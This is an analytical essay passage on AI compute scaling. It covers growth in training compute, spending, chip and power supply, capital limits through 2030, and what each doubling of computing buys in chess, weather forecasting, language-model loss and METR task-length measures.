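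Since 2020, Epoch AI's fitted trend has risen by a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. Counting between record models gives fewer. From GPT-3, the largest model of May 2020, to Grok 4, training compute doubled 10.7 times, or once every 5.7 months on average. GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 operations to train, which was probably high for its date and would lower the count.

If the record had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 operations by November 2026, three doublings above Grok 4. No run of that size is publicly known. Growth may have slowed, or companies may not have disclosed their largest runs.

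### How much comes from spending

Training compute equals the money spent on a run multiplied by the operations each dollar buys, so the number of times compute has doubled is the sum of the doublings in spending and in operations per dollar. Epoch AI reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and AI chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold.

| Source | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
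|---|---|---|
| Higher spending | 3.5× | 1.81 |
| Cheaper computing | 1.49× | 0.58 |
| Both together | 5.2× | 2.38 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 5× | 2.32 |

The sum is 0.06 doublings too high, mainly because the rates come from different data. The chip figure covers only the years since 2023, while the training compute figure starts in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows four- to sixfold a year, a range much wider than this gap.

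Older estimates agree less closely. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Multiplying this by the 1.35-fold yearly gain in price-performance that Epoch AI used in another analysis gives 1.7 doublings of training compute a year, about 0.4 fewer than for the ten largest models after 2018. Shorter number formats and better use of each chip may account for some of the difference.

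Epoch AI has also broken down the growth since 2018 by physical cause. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training took 1.53 times as long. These equal 0.50, 0.76 and 0.61 doublings a year. Their sum, 1.87, is less than the measured total of 2.06 because many models lack one of the three figures. More chips and longer runs account for 73 percent of the sum, close to the 76 percent that spending accounts for in the table.

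If budgets had stayed constant, training compute would have doubled every 1.7 years, as chip price-performance did. If budgets had grown as they did but chips had not improved, it would have doubled every 6.6 months. The growth in training compute therefore came much more from companies' increased spending than from better computers.

Spending on the largest known runs may already be growing more slowly. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to find that the record cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in March 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. This means the cost doubled every year through July 2026, compared with 3.5-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's trend. Missing data on closed models could explain this difference too.

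### Slower growth in the supply of computing

The total supply of AI computing is easier to observe because chip makers report their sales. Analysts express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold, doubling every 4.6 months. The data since 2024 hint at a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may also reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips began.

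Installed capacity responds to such changes with a delay because it includes chips from earlier years. It has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, growth in installed capacity will settle at that rate. This seems to be happening already, as a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly increase at 2.6-fold.

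Computing capacity at individual companies and sites has grown faster than the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, a doubling every six months. According to Epoch AI data, the largest data centre had 80,000 in August 2024 and 1.5 million in November 2026, a doubling every 6.4 months. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other company builds a larger one first, growth in the largest data centre's capacity after November 2026 will have slowed to a doubling every 11 months, or slightly less.

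### Why training can outgrow the supply for a few years

The compute of a training run is the product of four quantities:

C = s × K × t × u

K is the world's installed computing power, s the share of it that the run uses, t the length of the run and u the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. If K grows 2.5-fold a year and t and u stay constant, s has to double every year for C to grow fivefold.

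Training compute can grow faster than installed AI computing capacity for a while because a leading run still uses a small share of that capacity. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, estimates the share at about 2.5 percent while the run lasts. The 2024 study assumes that the best-equipped company might hold a third of all AI computing and put 80 percent of its part into one run, or 26 percent of the total, with a range of 16 to 40. Going from 2.5 to 26 percent takes 3.4 doublings, so training compute could outgrow capacity until early 2029. With a limit of 16 percent, this would end in 2028, and with 40 percent, late in 2029. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as capacity, unless runs became longer or used their chips better.

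Comparing whole companies' computing capacity with the world's gives a similar date. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If their capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples, a share of 20 percent would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five. For their capacity to keep quadrupling after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI computing every year.

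### What the 2024 study expected by 2030

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be in 2030 if only one constraint applied at a time. The last column of the table shows the number of doublings from Grok 4's training compute.

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (operations) | Doublings above Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 – 3 × 10^29 | 4.3–9.2 |
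| Power across the United States | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 – 2 × 10^30 | 5.3–12.0 |
| Chips, including packaging and memory | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 – 5 × 10^30 | 7.6–13.3 |
| Training data | 400 trillion – 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 – 2 × 10^32 | 6.9–18.6 |
| Communication delays | existing networks | 3 × 10^30 – 10^32 | 12.6–17.6 |

Epoch AI concluded that, given all the constraints together, a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, 8.6 doublings above Grok 4. It assumed fourfold growth a year, which has held so far. Google's Gemini Ultra took 5 × 10^25 operations in December 2023. Growth at that rate gives 4.5 × 10^26 for July 2025, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26.

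The wide range for data comes from uncertainty about how much images and video can replace text. A common rule is to use 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20 and the formula for language models becomes C = 0.3 × D². Doubling the data therefore allows two doublings of compute. The roughly 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web would be enough for about 8 × 10^28 operations. Text generated by models could raise this limit, but nobody knows by how much.

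### Electricity

Training Llama 3.1 took about 27 megawatts, since each of its 16,000 chips draws up to 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 5,000 times as large, or 12.3 doublings. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to halve energy use again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so it would rise about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts. US data centres of all kinds consumed a little over 20 gigawatts on average in 2024.

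The assumption about longer runs looks doubtful. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that leading runs have settled at about two months. If they stay near Llama's 72 days, the same calculation gives 17 GW. Epoch AI later forecast, with the Electric Power Research Institute, that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW.

Supply has grown faster than the study projected. The study projected that AI data centres in the United States would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030, which implies 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone rented 1.9 GW by then, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide would need 18 GW. If half of that was in the United States, as Epoch AI has assumed elsewhere, the country had about 9 GW. This estimate is rough, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also puts worldwide demand in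 the tens of gigawatts.

Power is unlikely to be too expensive. Building gas plants with carbon capture for a cluster of H100s and running them would add about 20 percent to the cost of the chips, and perhaps 40 percent by 2030, because chips get cheaper faster than they get more energy-efficient. Delays in supplying the power are a bigger problem than its cost. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but new transmission lines in the United States take about ten, and new power plants have waited five years on average for a grid connection.

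Developers can avoid some of the delay by spreading a run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. Signals take about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop, and each update of the model requires two such trips. A 300-day run could still make 240 million updates. Epoch AI estimates that this is enough for 6 × 10^31 operations, so the distance between sites matters little at the scales expected for 2030.

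### Chips, packaging and memory

When Epoch AI did its study, capacity for advanced packaging was scarcer than capacity for making logic dies. Advanced packaging joins the logic dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that sits beside the processor. The two million H100s that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship in 2024 would have used only about 5 percent of TSMC's capacity at the 5 nm node. TSMC planned to increase its packaging output from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 a month by the end of 2024, and then by 60 percent a year through 2026.

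Epoch AI used such plans to project that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year and the speed of each chip by 44 percent a year. Together, these would increase total computing power 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. It has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is in the upper half of that range.

A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company can obtain a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must reach about 100 million. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, so the total must double 2.3 more times. At nine months per doubling, it would pass 100 million in autumn 2027, well before 2030. Chip supply therefore seems less of a constraint than it did in 2024, if sales keep growing.

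A shortage of memory could still hold back the use of AI. The study's forecasts had HBM output or demand growing by 45 to 60 percent a year, or 0.5 to 0.7 doublings, while computing power grew by 1.3 doublings. Each unit of memory would then have to serve 1.6 to 1.7 times as many operations each year as the year before. So far, there is little sign that this gap has limited the use of AI. Epoch AI's index of capacity for running AI agents, which accounts for memory and for communication between chips, rose 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

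### How long a run can last

A developer can also get more computing out of the same chips by running them for longer. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which contributes half a doubling a year. But a developer who starts later can use better chips and better training methods. Suppose that these improve together at a logarithmic rate g and that the model has to be ready at a fixed date. A run that starts t years before that date is worth

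value = t × e^(−gt)

which is highest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that training methods become three times as efficient each year and that hardware price-performance grows 1.35-fold. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the trend since 2020, runs would reach this limit in May 2027, with a 90 percent confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

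When training runs stop getting longer, training compute will double every 6.5 months instead of every 5.2, unless developers add chips faster. If leading runs have settled at two months, this has already happened. A developer could still make its runs about four times longer, which would add two doublings of training compute.

A training run also has a minimum length, because the model processes its data in batches, one after another, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order. There is a short delay whenever chips exchange results. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so the delays add up. Epoch AI estimates that with existing networks they would keep a nine-month run below 10^32 operations, a limit too high to matter this decade.

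### Capital spending

In 2018, OpenAI thought the financial limit was distant because the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capital spending on AI chips and data centres alone would approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1 percent of world output.

Capital spending at the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70 percent a year. Together with the 1.49-fold annual gain in chip price-performance, this gives 2.5-fold annual growth in computing, which matches the measured increase in the computing power of chips sold. Higher spending accounts for 0.77 of the 1.34 doublings per year, a smaller share than in training compute. Leading developers have raised their budgets much faster than the industry as a whole. According to Epoch AI's listing *Our latest work*, spending on computing quadruples each year at Anthropic and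 triples at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then need loans, new shares or reserves to fund further growth in computing, which would therefore depend on whether investors expect AI revenue to keep rising. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, which helps to explain why investors have been willing to pay. Demand also pushed up the hourly price of renting a GPU by about 30 percent in early 2026, so part of the extra spending bought no extra computing.

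### Forecasts for 2030 and the limit of money

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, predicts that training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year and reach about 10^29 operations by 2030, which is 7.6 doublings above Grok 4. It also gives a figure of 1,000 times the compute of today's largest models, which would be 10 doublings, so its forecast is imprecise by two or three doublings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) predicts that the leading machine of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW. Epoch AI also found that a US government project on the scale of the Apollo programme could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, or 2 × 10^29 operations, the size that the 2024 study found feasible by 2030.

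In a more cautious article of May 2026, Epoch AI expects growth in the leading companies' computing to slow within a few years unless AI accelerates the whole economy. It does not expect growth to stop suddenly, because even constant spending adds chips every year and the chips keep improving. Growth may slow sooner for some kinds of training. In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said that they could keep expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, at its then-current rate for only one or two more years.

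The share of world output that people are willing to spend on AI limits how many more times the computing power bought each year can double. Suppose that AI capital spending is 1 percent of world output at the end of 2026 and keeps growing by 70 percent a year, while output grows by 5 percent in current dollars. The share then doubles 0.70 times a year. If the limit is 5 percent, the share has to double log₂ 5 = 2.3 times to reach it, which takes 3.3 years. In that time, spending doubles 2.6 times. Computing per dollar has been growing 45 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, and at that rate it doubles 1.8 times. The computing power bought each year therefore doubles 4.4 times before spending reaches the limit.

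| Share of world output | Reached | Doublings of yearly computing purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | mid-2028 | 1.9 |
| 5% | spring 2030 | 4.4 |
| 10% | late 2031 | 6.2 |

A share of 10 percent would be more than a third of all current world investment, including housing, roads and factories. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 percent adds fewer than two doublings, so the exact limit has little effect on the result.

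Training runs could grow somewhat more than this. If a leading run's share of installed capacity also rose from 2.5 to 26 percent, that would add 3.4 doublings, for a total of almost 8 by 2030. This is close to the forecast in *AI in 2030*, but it would leave no room to raise either the share or spending further. After that, growth could come only from economic growth and better chips. At the rates in this example, these would double the computing bought each year about every 20 months, the same doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found for training compute before 2010.

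## What each doubling buys in chess, weather forecasts and language models

If computing eventually doubles only every 20 months, the effect of that slowdown depends on how much each doubling improves results. In several fields with long records, each doubling has produced roughly the same gain as the one before, whereas Kurzweil's chessboard argument assumed that later doublings would have larger effects.

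### Five fields with long records

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected figures on computing power and results in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They fitted the same formula to each field:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Every tenfold increase in computing power then adds b, whatever the starting point, and every doubling adds 0.301 × b.

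| Field | Observations | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per doubling | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 73 points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 74 points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | error 0.33 °F smaller | 0.10 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 2.0 points | 87% |
| BP's offshore exploration wells | 33 | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 13 percentage points | 85% |

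The US weather agency, NOAA, cut the average error of its three-day forecasts from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Its computing power doubled about 27 times over those years, based on the growth rate Thompson and colleagues measured.

The way these programs work explains much of the pattern. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves. If each player always has 10 options, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and each extra move takes ten times as much computing, or 3.3 doublings. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height takes eight times as much computing, or three doublings. Forecasters would like blocks 1 km wide, with more layers and variables, which would take 2,000 times as much computing, or 11 doublings.

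The last column of the table probably overstates what hardware alone achieved. Software improved over the same decades, and a formula that includes only computing power counts those gains as hardware gains. Thompson and colleagues mention a study which found that a modern chess program on a home computer from 1994 would have played as well as the world champion Garry Kasparov, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1997.

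They defend the causal claim with experiments from these fields. NOAA, for example, lets a forecast run for two hours instead of one to see whether a computer twice as fast would give a better result. Such tests show that more computing helps, but not how much of the past progress it caused.

The evidence also varies in quality. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers and could work out the computing used in only five cases. For oil, they had to separate two large opposing trends. BP's computing grew by 70 percent a year, which they estimate added about 10 percentage points a year to its drilling success rate, but the loss of easy sites lowered that rate by 14 points a year. A small error in estimating one trend would considerably change the estimate of the other.

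### Rating points per doubling in chess

The chess data run from a 1957 program that played like a novice to the 2019 computer world championship. In that time, the computing power of chess programs grew about a hundred-million-fold, or 26.6 doublings. At 73 rating points per doubling, that growth would add about 1,940 points.

Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average,

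1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. An advantage of 73 points gives 0.60. A program on a computer twice as fast should therefore score about 60 percent against the same program on the old computer. The designers of Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, had expected slightly less, 200 points per tenfold increase or 60 per doubling.

In chess, the threshold that mattered was the world champion's strength, and spending on computers fell after programs reached it. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997. By 2021 the best program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human had reached, a lead equivalent to about nine doublings of computing power.

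### Scaling laws for language models

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and developers measure its error by a quantity called the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as training compute C grows. They usually take the form of a power law:

L(C) = E + k × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible error, which would remain even with unlimited computing because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the reducible error, where k is a constant and the exponent α determines how fast the reducible error shrinks as C grows. Each doubling of C multiplies the reducible error by 2^(−α). If α is 0.05, each doubling cuts the reducible error by about 3.4 percent, and halving it takes 20 doublings.

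Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported an exponent of about 0.05 in 2020, with E set to zero. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this in 2022. They estimated E and treated the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D separately:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

If a developer splits computing optimally between N and D, the reducible error falls with an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or 0.15. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data in 2024 and got a combined exponent of 0.18.

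| Estimate | Exponent | Cut in reducible error per doubling | Doublings to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.05 | 3.4% | 20 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.15 | 10% | 6.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.18 | 12% | 5.6 |

Hoffmann's larger exponents do not make further progress easier, because they apply only to the reducible part of the loss. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, Hoffmann's formula gives a fixed loss of 1.69 plus a reducible loss of 0.13. The next doubling would remove 0.013, or 0.7 percent of the total, compared with 3.4 percent under Kaplan's formula.

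A small fall in loss can still come with a large change in what a model can do. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that scores on a given test follow an S-curve as training compute grows, rising fastest in the middle.

### The length of tasks that models complete

Some measures of AI progress grow much faster than the fall in loss would suggest. METR's time horizon is the time humans need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The time horizon doubled 7.5 times in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, or once every 4.7 months.

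Growth seems to have sped up. *METR Time Horizons* estimates it at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. But the newest values are very uncertain. Opus 4.6 has a wide confidence interval, from 5 to 66 hours or 3.6 doublings, because it solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

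Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are 3.3 doublings. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls within the easy range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

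Errors in estimating how long tasks take people affect the time horizons more than the rate at which they double. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings.

Witkin raises a more serious objection in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are too unrealistic to support conclusions about real jobs because a computer can score them automatically and they involve no other people. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. It compares a two-hour task to what a new employee, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours.

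*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes harder tests that METR published in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

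Data from inside companies also give shorter lengths. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents completed real research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the two values for each month gives a 50 percent length of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. These lengths are well below METR's 12 hours, but their growth rate, one doubling in about five months, is similar to METR's. On the same curves, the 80 percent length is only 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. These figures are rough because each curve has only two points, but they fit Naam's objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that reliable performance on real work is growing much more slowly than in forecasts based on METR's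 chart.

### Falling prices and better software

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen about as fast as task length has grown. Gundlach and colleagues collected the cost of running models on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and October 2025. Among the models with the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months.

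How fast the price fell depended strongly on the level of ability. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The programming data were too sparse to show whether the price fell at all.

Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and competition. To isolate the effect of software, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, because sellers can hardly charge a large markup on them, and divided out the decline in hardware prices. They found that software efficiency improved about threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings. That is more than twice the 0.58 doublings a year that AI chips recently gained in performance per dollar.

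The price of a given level of ability has fallen, but users have spent the savings on better results. The cost of running the tests on the best models stayed level or rose, because newer models are larger and generate much more text before they answer.

### The same progress on two scales

Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many tests into one number, has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without extended reasoning gained 6 points a year. METR's task lengths grew exponentially over the same period, which is compatible with the index's straight-line rise.

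Both measures use a statistical method that places models and tasks on a common scale of ability and difficulty. In a simple version, which Nguyen and Fithian use as their baseline, a model of ability A succeeds with probability p at a task of length t, where

ln(p / (1 − p)) = A − B × log₂(t)

and B is a constant. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(A/B). If A rises by the same amount every year, t multiplies by the same factor every year. Linear growth in ability then appears as exponential growth in task length.

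Chess ratings work the same way. Each doubling of computing adds 73 points, which multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by 1.5, so the odds double with every 1.7 doublings. When computing grows exponentially, ratings rise steadily and the odds grow exponentially. Neither the Elo scale nor Epoch AI's index has a natural zero, so a percentage increase in either has no meaning.

This weakens Thompson and colleagues' finding for chess and Go, where the choice of scale determines the shape of the curve. It does not affect their finding for weather, because forecast error is measured in degrees, a physical unit. Task length and price also have real units, but an exponential rise in task length does not necessarily bring an exponential rise in value. A model that can do a ten-hour task may be worth more or less than ten times as much as one limited to one-hour tasks.

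### Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude

The modern version of Kurzweil's count uses factors of ten instead of doublings. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. AGI is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work as well as human experts. The progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken four years, and he compared it to the difference between a preschooler and a bright secondary-school pupil. He argued that if the causes of that improvement continued, a similar one should follow by 2027.

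He measured the causes in effective compute, which is computing multiplied by software efficiency. A new training method that reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations counts as much as a tenfold increase in hardware. Doublings of computing and software efficiency add up to give the doublings of effective compute, just as doublings of spending and operations per dollar add up to give the doublings of computing.

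In the abstract of a 2024 talk, published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. Together they give one order of magnitude a year, which is 3.3 doublings a year, or 13 in four years. He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", such as giving a chatbot tools and more time to think so that it can act as an agent.

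This argument improves on the chessboard because it compares one measured jump with another of the same size, rather than relying on a special square. Its weakest step is from effective compute to ability, because school ages are not a unit of measurement and the next 13 doublings may not bring as large an improvement as the last 13 did. Aschenbrenner could reply that past scaling had produced consistent gains, and later measurements by METR and Epoch AI support him on that point. But they do not show where AGI would lie on either scale.

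Adding software gains to hardware gains raises other problems. There may be no single rate of software progress to add, because the price declines differ so much between levels of ability. Gundlach and colleagues also measured efficiency in running models, but the count requires efficiency in training them. If researchers need computing to discover better methods, a slowdown in hardware would slow software too. Aschenbrenner himself treated a shortage of training data as a major uncertainty.

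His forecasts of the inputs have done well so far. The computing used in the largest known training run grew 25-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and Epoch AI's longer trend is 0.7. Software efficiency has improved by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, as he assumed. He expected the largest cluster in around 2026 to have the computing power of a million H100 chips, and the largest data centre has since passed that level.

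OpenAI's figures on research tasks show that progress on agents also went roughly in the direction he predicted. Other trend-based forecasts turned out too low. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later METR's estimate was already 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered her forecast much too conservative.

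It is still unclear whether AGI will arrive by 2027. OpenAI says that people remain central to its research, and its agents' success rates range from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. An agent that succeeds on only half of all tasks lasting a few hours cannot yet replace a researcher, although the success rate in March was half as high.

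### What slower growth in computing would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which software progress depends on computing. Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute, E the computing used for experiments and S software efficiency. They assume that Y depends on the product S × C, and that

dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × E^λ

with β and λ positive. The first factor allows for ideas becoming harder to find as software improves, and the second for experiments that produce new ideas. If E grows exponentially, S soon settles at a growth rate of λ/β times that of E. When training and experiments both take fixed shares of total computing, the growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of computing. If computing grows half as fast, the doubling time of task length becomes twice as long.

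They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models were trained with the same methods but different amounts of computing. Task length rose approximately as a power law of training compute over four orders of magnitude, although it levelled off somewhat at the highest amounts of compute. They estimated software progress at 3.5-fold a year, close to the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues.

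One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth in its computing power slows from about 2028. Models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay grows to seven years because models reach that standard later, so more of the progress has to happen during the slow period.

The delay for the 50 percent milestone now looks too long. If Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks in February 2026 and the time horizon doubles every seven months, the horizon would reach a month of work, about 167 hours, in spring 2028. Even starting from the lower end of METR's interval, it would reach a month in early 2029. Much of the growth would therefore come before the projected slowdown had much effect.

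A more basic uncertainty is whether computing alone limits software research. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version in which labour contributes. If labour and computing matter equally and had been growing at the same rate, halving only the growth of computing would slow software progress by a quarter instead of a half. With training compute growing fivefold a year and software efficiency 3.5-fold, the growth rate of effective compute would then fall by 39 percent instead of 50.

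AI systems may already supply some of that labour. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. If that is right, a slowdown in computing would delay progress less than the main model predicts. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, including the analysis of what might limit further acceleration.
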